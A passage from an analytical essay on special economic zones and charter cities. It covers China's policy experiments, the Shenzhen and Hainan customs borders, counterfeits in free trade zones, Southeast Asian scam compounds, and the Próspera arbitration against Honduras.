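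Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Towards economically dynamic Special Economic Zones in emerging countries*, analysed the same zones and also found no consistent link between incentives and growth. Being near a big city and a large market mattered more, as did whether the country already had some industry. This makes it hard to judge a rule by how well its zone does, because location can hide a useful rule's benefits or make a useless rule look effective. Night lights are too crude a measure to show that the rules had no effect, but if the effect is too small to detect across 346 zones, a minister looking at one zone is unlikely to see it.

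Zones seem to help their neighbours. Frick and Rodríguez-Pose (2019), in *Are special economic zones in emerging countries a catalyst for the growth*, drew circles around the same 346 zones and measured how much brighter the area inside each circle became. The table shows how many percentage points of extra growth in nearby light went with ten extra points of growth inside the zone.

| Radius of the circle | Simple comparison | Allowing for differences between regions |
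|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 20 km | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 50 km | 2.2 | 0.2 (could be chance) |

The right-hand column is the better guide, because a regional boom with some other cause will brighten both the zone and its surroundings. In that column, the benefits have almost disappeared 50 kilometres from the zone. Zones far from a city also benefited their surroundings less, perhaps because there were fewer firms and workers nearby to trade with. So a government that accepts some risk in return for a zone should expect the gains to be local, though the risk may spread further.

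Yusuf, writing for the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, thinks governments should stop building zones. Zones made sense when tariffs were high and red tape was widespread, but the world's average tariff fell from 15 percent in 1990 to 5.2 percent in 2017. Governments kept adding zones, and by 2022 the UN's trade and development body counted 7,000 in 145 countries. Yusuf thinks most have disappointed or failed, at a high cost in lost taxes and underused infrastructure, though rigorous studies of costs and benefits are scarce. If a rule still holds business back, Yusuf thinks the government should change it for the whole country.

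That is convincing where the government already knows the rule is bad and can change it. But China's reformers in 1980 didn't know which market rules would work, and their opponents could block a national reform. Yusuf's criticism fits best where a zone is no longer an experiment because it has kept its privileges for decades and nobody has decided whether to extend or end them.

### Why good trials disappoint

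China has run far more policy trials than any other country, most of them in ordinary cities and counties rather than special zones. A ministry picks a few "experimentation points", local governments write their own plans, and the ministry adds more places in later rounds if it likes the results. Officials call this going "from point to surface". *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. They lasted two and a quarter years on average.

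China's main planning agency says that trial sites should be fairly representative of the country, but in 80.7 percent of the experiments, the sites were richer on average than the places left out. In about half of the experiments, the gap was too large to put down to chance. Carbon trading, for example, started in 2011 in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and four other relatively developed places before going national ten years later.

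Wang and Yang found evidence against two possible good reasons for this. One is that a complicated policy might need a capable local government, but simple policies had slightly more skewed sites than complex ones. The other is that the ministry might already know the policy works and want to start somewhere easy, but the skew was worse when the outcome was uncertain, which is when a fair test matters most. Wang and Yang also simulated a government that wanted to get good results from its trials and persuade doubters, and even that government would have chosen much less skewed sites.

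Local leaders' ambitions and ministers' loyalties together explain nearly half of the skew. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22 percent more likely to be promoted, while those in failed experiments gained nothing. Ambitious leaders therefore signed up for more trials. When someone who used to work in a province took over a ministry, that ministry gave the province 29 percent more experiments.

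Once a trial began, local governments tried unusually hard to make it succeed. Each experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant area by about 5 percent, and by more where the leaders had better promotion prospects. When the policy went national, the counties that had not taken part in the trial did not increase their spending in the same way. The trial had therefore tested the policy with extra money and attention that the rest of the country did not get.

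The central government could have corrected for all this if it had noticed, but Wang and Yang found that it gave policies credit for local windfalls and politicians' ambition. Some counties happened to receive extra money from land sales during a trial, which made local results look better but was not evidence that the policy was any good. Yet if a participating county's land revenue doubled, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. A change of local leader that brought in someone with much more to gain from promotion raised the likelihood by about 7 points.

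After policies went national, their effect on growth in a typical county elsewhere was 74 percent smaller than at the trial sites. The places that gained most resembled the trial sites. Because those sites were disproportionately rich, the trials also tended to produce policies that suited rich places.

One of the 633 experiments shows how a longer trial can correct the mistake. From 2003, the government let provinces run some counties directly, bypassing the prefectures (the level of government in between), hoping this would help the counties grow. The first counties were well off, and they benefited. If officials had stopped after two years, they would have had good reason to think the reform worked. In later rounds it reached poorer counties, and their economies did worse than before. Wang and Yang calculate that a national version would have had no net effect, because some counties' gains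 would have cancelled others' losses. The experiment ended in 2015, after more than a thousand counties had taken part, and the government did not extend the reform nationwide.

The process did reject many ideas, as about 46 percent of the experiments never led to a national policy even though the ministries had thought all of them promising enough to try. Wang and Yang also did not compare China with a country that legislates without trials, which might well do worse. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Wang and Yang (2025), keeps the main conclusions about site selection, extra effort and the government's misreading of results.

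### Someone has to be in charge

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls the Chinese method "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials try things out, but the central government protects the trials and decides which results count. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann, 2008) argues that successive trials helped China's leaders to reorganise state-owned companies despite powerful interests opposed to change. The trials were therefore partly a way of winning an argument, and anyone using them that way will be tempted to choose a site where success is likely. Putting a zone next to Hong Kong was a good way to persuade sceptics in 1980, but it was a poor test of what market rules would do for an average Chinese county.

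*The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu, 2011) describes a hierarchy in which local governments run most of the economy, but the central government appoints and promotes their leaders and so can reward those whose trials go well. A failed trial disrupts one region rather than the whole country, which lowers the political risk of trying. Xu says that almost all of the successful reforms of the previous three decades began as local experiments. This is weak evidence that starting locally helps reforms succeed, because the same would be true if nearly all reforms, including the failures, began locally.

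Even with a central government in charge, the best rules don't always spread. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced policy ideas through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80 percent of new ideas came from local governments. Nearly a quarter of those ended up in national pilots or directives. But when the politician who had started a policy left, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by about 40 percent, and cities whose leaders were rivals for promotion were less likely to copy each other. Some useful rules presumably failed to spread for reasons unrelated to their merits.

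Since 2013 China's central government has taken more control. Luo and colleagues found that inventing policies no longer helps a local leader's career, while complying quickly with orders from above does. As a result, some provinces have built wind farms despite having little wind. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* disputes that experimentation has declined under Xi Jinping, and argues that pressure from the top has made it obligatory. These accounts are compatible. A leader who has to run a trial may be even less willing than a volunteer to report that it went badly.

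The Chinese government can copy a rule that works, correct one that doesn't, or close the site. It has seldom needed to close a site publicly. Wang and Yang note that ministries rarely cancel a failed experiment and instead stop adding new places to it. This works well for a bad labour contract, which hurts workers in one city until somebody changes it and spreads only if officials elsewhere adopt it. Declining to expand a trial would not stop a harm that spreads without anyone's permission. And when separate countries run the trials, no ministry above them can copy a rule, correct it or close a site.

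### Growth doesn't measure safety

Nearly all of this evidence concerns growth. Economists measured GDP, investment and light at night, and Chinese officials earned promotion for GDP growth. Light at night doesn't show whether a factory is poisoning a river. Xu warns that local leaders who compete on growth may neglect their other duties, or even race to the bottom on them. China's trials did much better at opening up business opportunities, where officials could share the benefits, than at providing social goods, which need public pressure and strict enforcement from the centre. The growth figures also leave out crimes that zones can attract, such as smuggling.

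Rare disasters are even harder to learn about, because a dangerous trial will usually end without one. In the earlier example, the careful jurisdiction had a 0.1 percent chance of a serious accident per year, and the permissive one had a 2 percent chance. Over the two and a quarter years of an average Chinese experiment, the careful jurisdiction would have a 99.8 percent chance of avoiding a serious accident, and the permissive one about 96 percent. Both would most likely report no accidents to the ministry, although one is twenty times as dangerous as the other. Even over 46 years, as long as Shenzhen has been a zone, the permissive jurisdiction would have about a 40 percent chance of no serious accident.

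With more zones, a government could learn sooner whether a rule is safe. To be 95 percent confident that the risk of an accident is below 0.1 percent a year, it would need about 3,000 years of accident-free operation, which a hundred similar zones could supply in thirty years. If the true risk were 2 percent a year, those hundred zones would have an 87 percent chance of at least one accident in the first year. The government would then discover quickly that the rule is dangerous, and with fairly little harm if the accident hurt only the zone where it happened. But if the accident hurt everyone, the government would have caused the disaster it wanted to avoid.

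## What have zone borders kept in, and what has escaped?

Governments have mostly used fences, checkpoints and customs officers to keep a zone's harms inside it. These have worked fairly well for goods and vehicles when the guards wanted to stop them, but hardly at all for online fraud.

### The fence around Shenzhen

Shenzhen's zone was separated from Hong Kong by a "first line" and from the rest of China by a "second line", which cut the city of Shenzhen in two. Construction of the second line began in June 1982, guards began trial checks in August 1984, and the line came fully into use in April 1986, when the zone was more than five years old. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Construction of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone control line* (2022) describes 84.6 kilometres of barbed wire and patrol route, with 17 checkpoints and 23 gates for farmers.

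Guards on the line checked goods and people. Factories in the zone could import materials and machinery duty-free, and the government wanted to stop anyone smuggling these imports inland, according to China Banking News' *Borders Officially Abolished Around Shenzhen Special Economic Zone*. The factories mostly made goods for export. They needed approval and customs clearance to sell in the rest of China, according to Gu, Hu and Li (2026) in *The Spatial Effects of Labor Mobility Restrictions*.

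The checks on people were partly meant to relieve pressure on the Hong Kong border. A worker from elsewhere in China needed a letter from a factory, then a border pass from the county police. The pass usually lasted less than a year. At a road checkpoint, passengers got out, walked through a hall to show their passes, and got back in.

It's hard to say how much smuggling the fence prevented, because nobody can count goods that slip past unnoticed. But Gu and colleagues found indirect evidence that it was a barrier to workers. They compared areas just inside and just outside the line, which were otherwise much alike, so any sudden difference there was probably related to the line. More new firms set up just outside, even though taxes were lower inside, and the gap was much larger in industries that need a lot of workers. Firms inside couldn't easily hire people who lived outside because the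 fence hindered commuting. The gap has outlasted the fence, so the border has reduced business in the zone's older districts for a long time, if not permanently.

In 2010 the government extended the zone to all of Shenzhen, so the same rules applied on both sides of the fence. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Cancellation of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone control line* (2022) puts daily traffic through the fence's 16 land checkpoints at more than 1.1 million vehicles and 5 million people. China's cabinet abolished the control line in January 2018.

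### Hainan in 1985 and 2025

In the mid-1980s Hainan, a large island off China's south coast, could import foreign goods at reduced duty, but the sea did not keep those goods on the island. Between January 1984 and March 1985 Hainan imported vehicles worth $1.5 billion, about 43 times its original quota of foreign exchange. Traders resold cars, televisions and video recorders on the mainland at a large profit. According to one allegation at the time, there were more than 89,000 cars.

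Cars are easy for customs officers to spot. The border failed because officials on Hainan had allowed the imports and the island gained from the resales, while the rest of the country lost the duty and the foreign currency. In 1984 a Hainan official still maintained that the resales had approval from the very top, although the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong, the province Hainan then belonged to, called the profits illegal. Lei Yu, the head of Hainan's government, lost his job over the scandal, according to *Relations between Hong Kong and China* (1987), a British Foreign Office file.

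China gave Hainan another chance on 18 December 2025, when it began to run the whole island as a separate customs area, with a first customs line facing the rest of the world and a second facing the mainland. China's State Council says the share of product types that can enter Hainan without tariffs rose from 21 to 74 percent, from 1,900 items to more than 6,600. CGTN (2025) counts eight ports on the first line and ten on the second. EyeShenzhen's *Hainan launches island-wide special customs operations* (2025) explains that goods can circulate on the island without the usual taxes, but customs officers charge the normal tariffs and taxes if a trader ships them to the mainland.

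A company can avoid the tariff if processing in Hainan adds at least 30 percent to the value of the goods. Yicai Global's *Hainan Island Gets Ready to Become China's First Free Trade Port* gives the example of Argentine beef worth 356,000 yuan, which would normally owe almost 43,000 yuan in duty. A Hainan company turns it into jerky and sells it on the mainland for 500,000 yuan. The value added is

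(500,000 − 356,000) / 356,000 ≈ 40%

so the company owes no duty. By October 2025, 129 companies had joined a pilot of this scheme and saved about 860 million yuan in tariffs.

Hainan's second line therefore charges duty on most goods without stopping them. This is a better design than a ban, because a trader who pays full duty on a car at the second line has little reason to route it through Hainan. The weak point is probably the declared price. Any price above about 463,000 yuan puts the jerky over the 30 percent threshold, and a company selling to its own mainland branch has some freedom to set that price. The arrangement is not quite a year old, so it is too early to say how often companies do this.

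### Fakes in free trade zones

Counterfeits are harder to spot than cars, since a good fake handbag looks like a handbag. In 2018 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and EUIPO, the EU's intellectual property office, published a study of whether economies with more free trade zones export more fakes. Wajsman (2018), in *Trade in Counterfeit Goods And Free Trade Zones*, sets out the method. The researchers took the number and size of zones from a university database, and the value of fake exports from an earlier OECD and EUIPO study, which had put the world trade in fakes at $461 billion, or 2.5 percent of all trade. They then fitted an equation to data for 2011 to 2013, which with its coefficients written out is

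ln C_it = α + β ln X_i + γ ln Z_it + δ_t + ε_it

C_it is the estimated value of fakes that economy i exported in year t, and X_i measures its zones. Z_it covers other possible influences, including total exports, income per person, corruption and bureaucracy. δ_t accounts for anything that affected all economies in the same year, and ε_it is what the equation leaves unexplained.

On average, each additional zone in an economy was associated with 5.9 percent more exports of counterfeit goods. Doubling the number of firms in the zones was associated with about 22 percent more (β = 0.29), and doubling the number of employees with about 16 percent more (β = 0.21).

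This is an association. X_i has no t, so each economy has one figure for its zones across all three years. The researchers therefore could not see what happened to fakes when a country opened a zone, as Alder and colleagues could with growth in Chinese cities. They compared countries with many zones to countries with few, and those countries differ in other ways. For example, a country that makes a lot of shoes and handbags may build zones to export them and also have many people who know how to make fakes. The estimates of fake exports also draw on customs seizures, and officers who already distrust zones may search shipments from them more often.

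Wajsman goes further and concludes that zones affect the trade and that counterfeiters regularly misuse them. Some of the 5.9 percent probably is cause and effect, because there are obvious ways for it to happen. OECD (2025) describes criminals using poorly supervised zones to make counterfeits, store them, pass them through on the way to somewhere else, or divert them into the host country's own market. There is also a common but mistaken belief that police and customs have no authority inside a zone. (Wajsman's slides put it well: "duty-free" does not mean "law-free".)

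### The OECD's remedy

In October 2019 the OECD adopted a Recommendation on transparency in free trade zones. It advises governments to make sure that officials can inspect a zone and see its records at any time, to supervise the zone's perimeter, and to keep out people convicted of economic crimes. There is no penalty for ignoring this advice. The Recommendation also advises governments to encourage zones to follow a voluntary code of conduct, under which a zone oversees the companies inside it and cooperates with investigators. Under a certification scheme, outside auditors check whether a zone complies.

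The incentive for zones to follow the code is supposed to come from abroad. The OECD asks governments to inspect shipments from zones that don't follow it more strictly, so that shipping from those zones becomes slow and expensive.

Five years later, the OECD surveyed the Recommendation's 39 adherents on their progress. Twenty replied, and only 12 of those had free trade zones or laws to which the Recommendation could apply.

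| Measure | Adherents reporting it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Officials can demand records and inspect goods at any time | 12 |
| Officials supervise the perimeter and control what goes in and out | 10 |
| The law bars people convicted of economic or financial crimes | 6 |
| Companies must be physically in the zone and disclose their clients | 6 |
| Zones apply the code of conduct | 6 |
| The government has taken steps to encourage zones to apply the code | 4 |

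The OECD considers the Recommendation largely implemented. But the laws in the top row were already in force before 2019, so the Recommendation can't have produced them, and implementation has been worst for the newer parts. Governments can also treat the code loosely. Britain made it a requirement in its freeport bidding documents, yet told the OECD that it would consider applying the code once the programme was more established. Barcelona was the first zone to pass certification, with no faults found, and Costa Rica has joined the pilot. Both volunteered to be audited, and a zone that depends on business from counterfeiters is unlikely to do so.

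Much of the problem also lies outside the adherents, which in May 2025 were the 38 OECD members and the EU. Panama, which hosts the Colón zone, was not among them. Neither were Laos, Myanmar, Cambodia and the Philippines, where the harms that have escaped from zones are much worse than counterfeit goods.

### The scam compounds

Criminal groups in these four countries run online fraud from guarded compounds, some with hundreds of workers. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, reported in April 2025 that compounds were dotted around special economic zones and other border areas (*Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, Scoop, 2025). In a typical scam, known as "pig butchering", the scammer befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks, then persuades them to put their savings into a fake investment.

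Zones suited these groups because someone in authority would sell them protection. Loughlin (2025) describes how investors left China after its crackdown on online gambling and got land, licences and security guarantees through officials, tycoons and military intermediaries. In *Cybercrimes, Human Trafficking, and Cryptocurrency in Southeast Asia's Special Economic Zones*, Bruno (2026) adds that private companies ran many of the zones with little supervision. A Chinese businessman under sanctions effectively controls the Golden Triangle zone in Laos, which has its own security forces and border controls. When the pandemic emptied the region's casinos in 2021, criminals turned the buildings into scam centres and held workers in the staff dormitories. The walls kept in the workers, whose bosses had taken their passports.

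The Philippine compounds grew mostly out of licences for offshore gambling companies rather than zones. *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* (Gil, 2026) describes a former scam centre in Manila, a few hundred metres from government offices and embassies. The centre had a karaoke room for the bosses and a torture chamber for workers who missed their quotas. A logbook listed politicians, local officials and police officers among the guests.

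The industry employs at least 300,000 people, many of them trafficked, according to UNICRI (2026), a UN crime research institute. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that UNODC has identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the compounds.

AI has made these workers more productive. Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026) says the tools listed in UNODC's July 2026 report include generated phishing messages, live deepfake video and voice calls, and machine translation that lets one group target victims in many languages at once. But AI hasn't replaced the staff. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 a recruiter was still offering $4,000 to $5,000 a month to hire a model to work nights in Pakistan,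 and was looking for a "real model" to work in Vietnam. An analyst who has read thousands of such advertisements says they usually seek attractive women for video calls in romance scams.

UNODC estimates that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026) reported that losses had at least tripled since 2023, but the comparison is rough because UNODC's (2024) estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023 covered only East and Southeast Asia. Neither range includes the United States, which reported losing $10 billion to the region's scammers in 2024. In Australia, a former university professor and his wife lost more than $2.5 million after clicking on an advertisement for a low-risk pension investment.

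H_out is enormous, and H_in can be small if it counts only harm to a government's own citizens. Some scammers keep H_in small on purpose. Le describes a group that rented a hotel in northern Vietnam in June 2026 and defrauded people in Japan, China, Taiwan, the United States, India and South Korea. To avoid attention, the group hired almost no Vietnamese staff and did not target Vietnamese people.

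The gains can tempt a host government to look away. Bruno, writing for a Washington think tank, puts the compounds' income at more than 30 percent of GDP in Laos and 40 percent in Cambodia. These figures are guesses about a hidden trade, and much of the money presumably leaves the country, but even a tenth of that income would be hard for a poor country's officials to ignore.

### What a gate can't check

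Customs officers could have stopped Hainan's cars if their superiors had wanted them to. A car has to leave an island by ship, is easy to recognise, and can be held at the port so that it never reaches the buyer. A fraudulent video call leaves as encrypted data mixed in with other traffic, and even an official who could watch it might see only a pleasant person talking about investments. By the time the victim recognises the fraud, the money has gone. A government also can't charge for the call on its way out, as Hainan does with beef, because scammers won't declare it. AI services and model weights leave a country over the internet, as these calls do.

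A government can cut the connection altogether, though this would also cut off any honest businesses that share it. Some governments have shut down illegal cross-border internet links that served the compounds. The Star's *UN sounds alarm on scam expansion* (2025) reports that compounds across the region have moved from land-based connections to Starlink, a satellite internet service, sometimes because of such shutdowns. Customs officers can seize satellite equipment. But according to Koroleva, smugglers hide it among legitimate cargo shipped between Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, and once a dish is installed, the fraud conducted through it does not pass through customs.

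### Where the scammers went

The compounds are easy to find, so governments have raided them. Cambodia began a year-long campaign against them in July 2025. In August 2026 it said that it had shut more than 700 compounds, that none were left, and that it was holding more than 3,400 suspects for trial, according to CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026).

But a few months earlier, in April 2026, Amnesty International had identified 86 compounds, up from 53 a year before, and found signs of state action at only 24, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). Officials were then claiming action against more than 250. The rise could partly reflect better searching, and Cambodia may have closed some of the 86 by August, but most of the people who ran the closed compounds seem to have escaped. Mark Taylor,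 a consultant who used to work for the American aid agency in Cambodia, told Le that the authorities had arrested forced labourers and left most of the owners and managers alone. Some of the workers, stranded without money or papers, have considered going back to the scam centres.

The owners moved to hotels, flats and villas in Cambodia and to other countries. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026. Officials and researchers there blamed groups from Cambodia and Myanmar that had come for the relaxed visa rules, good telecommunications and weak enforcement. The group in the Vietnamese hotel had brought its equipment and data from Cambodia. In October, Vietnamese police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese, and estimated that the group had taken nearly $2 million.

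UNODC had reported in April 2025 that the syndicates were already spreading beyond the region as a hedge against raids. In July 2026, UNODC analyst Seong Jae Shin said of the raided centres, "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped." The agency's loss estimate runs only to the end of 2025, so it can't show whether the Cambodian campaign has reduced losses since then.

Scammers who learned the trade in a compound can work almost anywhere. Chinese sellers on Telegram offer stolen databases, scripts and money laundering, which a new operation once had to provide for itself. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese investigator, told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000 to start. A group that small can operate without a zone or a tycoon's protection, and the police have to find it in an ordinary villa.

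## What happens when a charter city's rules are guaranteed for decades?

Honduras is in a harder position than Cambodia, where scam bosses can't sue the government for closing their compounds. In 2022 Honduras repealed the law behind Próspera, the private charter city on the island of Roatán. The investors took the country to international arbitration, arguing that it had promised to keep the rules there stable for decades.

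### From Romer's idea to the ZEDEs

The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009. A poor country would set aside empty land and write a founding charter for a city there. A richer country with a good reputation would act as guarantor, running the courts and police or at least making sure nobody tampered with the rules. Anyone who liked the charter could move in. Romer's model was Hong Kong, where Britain had supplied the institutions, but in a charter city the host country would invite the foreign government in. In one of Romer's examples, Canada would run a city at Guantánamo Bay.

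In 2011 Honduras created "special development regions" on Romer's advice. Opponents filed more than 50 constitutional challenges, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a left-wing account hostile to the zones. Romer withdrew in September 2012, after the government signed an agreement with a private developer without showing it to the oversight commission that Romer was supposed to chair. The Supreme Court struck down the law creating the regions the next month. In December, Congress removed the four judges who had led the ruling, though the immediate dispute was over a law to purge the police.

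Congress then passed a similar law in 2013 for "zones for employment and economic development" (ZEDEs), and the new court upheld it in 2014. *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras* reports that many observers attributed the law's passage to corruption.

The ZEDEs had no guarantor country. A committee appointed by the Honduran government oversaw them, private companies could found them, and investors relied on contracts and treaties for protection. If a danger came to light, a guarantor such as Canada could have tightened a safety rule, whereas an arbitration tribunal can only decide, often years later, whether the host country broke its commitments and what it owes.

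### A menu of rules

Próspera's founders applied for a zone on 29 December 2017, and the committee certified it the same day, according to the *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) from ICSID, the World Bank body that administers disputes between investors and states. The zone had its own taxes and could set up its own police. Honduran criminal law still applied, and Honduras kept control of matters such as defence, foreign relations and elections.

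A company in a regulated industry, such as medicine, banking or construction, chooses the rules it will follow. It can adopt the rules of a country on an approved list, or write its own and ask the zone to approve them. It can also operate without detailed rules and accept general liability for any harm under the zone's common-law code. A clinic in the Caribbean could follow Norwegian medical rules, but Norwegian inspectors would not check its compliance.

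Insurers are supposed to do much of the inspector's job. Próspera describes this as "Private insurers replace monopoly regulators". Companies in these industries must carry liability insurance, and an insurer that expects to pay for a clinic's mistakes has reason to check its work, charge more if it is careless, or refuse to cover it. This has worked elsewhere. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring American boilers in 1866 and sent engineers to inspect them, because it had to pay when they exploded.

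Disputes between patients and clinics go by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center, a Texan company that the zone's founders set up with several American judges and legal scholars. The center is also one of the three companies suing Honduras, so a patient might reasonably question whether it would be impartial in a claim against the zone itself.

The founders' appointees can also block changes to the rules, because they hold four of the nine seats on the zone's council, which needs a two-thirds majority to act. Próspera can't raise taxes above 7.5 percent of the zone's GDP, and it says that to earn more it has to employ fewer bureaucrats. This discourages pointless paperwork but also the hiring of safety inspectors.

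### Repeal, ruling and claim

In March 2021, the official in charge of Próspera signed a "legal stability agreement" with the founders' company. They amended it on 18 November, ten days before Xiomara Castro, who had campaigned against the zones, won the presidential election.

In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the ZEDE law. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but that amendment never got the second two-thirds vote it needed in the next session.

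The investors filed their case in December 2022 and put their losses at about $10.8 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's annual output. In February 2024 Honduras gave notice that it was leaving ICSID, and it was out by August. Leaving did not end the case, because a state can't withdraw consent it has already given. The country's trade agreement with the United States also lets investors bring claims under other arbitration rules.

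On 20 September 2024, Honduras's Supreme Court declared the zones' legal framework unconstitutional from the start, reversing the 2014 decision. A court spokesman said that this made existing zones illegal too, but that the court would have to explain how to deal with them, according to Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional*. Próspera ZEDE replied in *Honduran Supreme Court’s ZEDE Ruling Threatens Livelihoods of Thousands of Honduran Families* (2024) that the ruling didn't apply to people in its zone because the law guaranteed them 50 years of stability.

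Each side thinks the other's judges were political. The investors call the 2024 court "stacked". Astral Codex Ten's *Prospera Declared Unconstitutional* argues that the conservatives had packed the earlier court, while Castro's side filled the later one by the routine process. Either way, the court's reading of the constitution changed when the government did, which is the kind of risk a stability guarantee is supposed to remove.

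The length of the guarantee is itself in dispute.

| Reading | Basis | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| The investors' | Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stability, and its trade agreement with the United States entitles American investors to equal treatment | After 50 years |
| The agreement's own term | It runs to January 2064 or until ten years after repeal of the ZEDE law, whichever comes first | April 2032 |
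| Honduras's | The agreement doesn't bind the state, and the Supreme Court has declared its legal basis void from the start | It never began |

The claim has shrunk considerably. In its *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), Honduras Próspera asks the tribunal to restore the investors' rights and cover their losses so far, or else to award $1.63 billion. The investors' experts estimate that the business would have been worth $1.69 billion without the repeal and is worth $63.7 million with it. Most of the $1.69 billion comes from profits they expect the city would have earned. By late 2024, the city had attracted over $100 million in funding and had 235 start-ups and more than 950 employees, according to Pirate Wires' *what happens when your city is deemed illegal*, a sympathetic account.

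Honduras has since changed government again, and its new president, Nasry Asfura, from the conservative party that created the zones, signed the ICSID convention on 6 March 2026. At the ceremony, Asfura called it part of the predictability investors require (ICSID, 2026). Indigenous and human rights groups object that the system puts foreign capital above their rights, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). LatinNews' *Honduras rejoins WB investment dispute panel* (2026) reports that membership took effect on 16 August.

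The new government is still fighting the case. In early January, before Asfura took office, Honduras had asked the tribunal to decide six objections before hearing the rest of the case. The first was that the trade agreement lets a state protect its "essential security" interests. The tribunal refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), dated 19 March. It thought the security argument probably belonged with the main dispute and would need a close look at the facts. So after more than three years, the tribunal had not decided whether the defence most relevant to a dangerous activity would work.

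The change of government has not restored the zones either. *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026), an investors' guide from September 2026, describes them as legally void. Próspera has carried on anyway, and that month it swore in a "civil prosecutor". The attorney general responded with a criminal complaint accusing two people connected with the zone of treason and usurping public functions (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). Próspera proposed talks the next day (El Heraldo, 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*). The tribunal planned to visit Roatán in October to see what the investors had built.

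### What people tried there

The best-known experiment in Próspera is a gene therapy from Minicircle, an American start-up. The therapy uses injections of small rings of DNA to make the body produce more follistatin, a protein that helps muscle grow. American regulators have not approved it. Customers have paid about $25,000, among them the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who promoted it in 2023 as part of an attempt to slow ageing.

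The results Minicircle has released come from a few dozen people, with no placebo group. People who fly to a Caribbean island for a muscle treatment probably also exercise and watch their diet, so their gains are weak evidence that the injection works. A small trial is also likely to miss a rare harm. If the treatment caused a serious complication in one patient in 500, a trial of 40 people would have about a 92 percent chance (0.998^40) of including no cases.

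Patients bear most of the risk of this kind of gene therapy, although doctors at home may have to treat complications. That makes it a fairly good candidate for zoning. It is less useful as an experiment, because the zone lets a company sell a treatment without first running a trial that would show other places whether to allow it.

Montana has come closest to copying the idea. Senate Bill 535, signed in May 2025, lets licensed clinics offer experimental treatments to anyone who gives informed consent, including healthy people. Longevity campaigners, some with links to Próspera, had lobbied for it. But the law builds on Montana's own 2023 "right to try" law, and it is stricter than Próspera's menu. A treatment must have completed a phase 1 trial (a first, small test of safety), the state licenses the clinics, and federal drug law still applies. Montana also has not promised to keep the law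 for 50 years, so if a treatment harms people, legislators can change the law without compensating clinics for decades of lost profits.

Congress has passed no law to create "freedom cities" in the United States. In early 2025 a lobbying group with links to Próspera said it was drafting a bill to exempt such cities from some federal regulation, including the rules on drug trials and nuclear reactors.

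### When a danger turns up later

Investors have good reasons to want a guarantee. A port or a hospital takes decades to pay for itself and can't be moved when the government changes. Honduras elects a president every four years. If a project had a one-in-four chance of being cancelled after each election (an invented figure), its chance of surviving five elections would be 0.75^5, or about 24 percent. Few people would build at those odds unless they expected enormous profits. Próspera's founders say that Honduras cancelled the zones' legal framework without arranging a transition, which left the title to Próspera's land in doubt. They say the dispute prevented them from raising the $500 million they had hoped for.

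A government that can cancel a project without paying compensation can do so for bad reasons. It might wait until investors have built a port and then take it, or use a safety scare as an excuse to cancel. Requiring compensation discourages this.

But compensation discourages justified changes as well. In the earlier notation, a government that looks after only its own people will stop an activity when the local harm, H_in, is greater than the local gain, B. If stopping it means paying the investors compensation of C, the government will wait until

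H_in > B + C

Take the earlier example, with a gain of 10, a local harm of 2 and a harm abroad of 30, and suppose scientists discover that the local harm is really 15. Without a guarantee, the government would stop the activity, which would also spare foreigners their harm of 30. If it must pay investors 10 in compensation, stopping would lose it 20 (the compensation plus the gain) and avoid only 15 in local harm, so it lets the activity continue. The world is then 35 worse off than if the activity had stopped. The compensation doesn't affect that total because it would only move money from the government to the investors.

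The United States faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. Regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count "goodwill", an accounting entry, towards the capital they had to hold. After many savings banks collapsed, Congress restricted the practice in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the rule but that the government had to pay for breaking its promise. The United States was rich enough to afford that, but even the reduced claim against Honduras comes to about $150 per inhabitant.

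Honduras's trade agreement leaves some room for safety rules, because ordinary, non-discriminatory measures to protect health, safety or the environment will only rarely count as expropriation. But the investors are also suing under the stability agreement, which promises "General Stabilization of Law and Policy" as well as protection against discrimination. The arbitration may not settle how far such a promise applies to safety rules, because Honduras repealed the ZEDE law over sovereignty, not over harm from a treatment.

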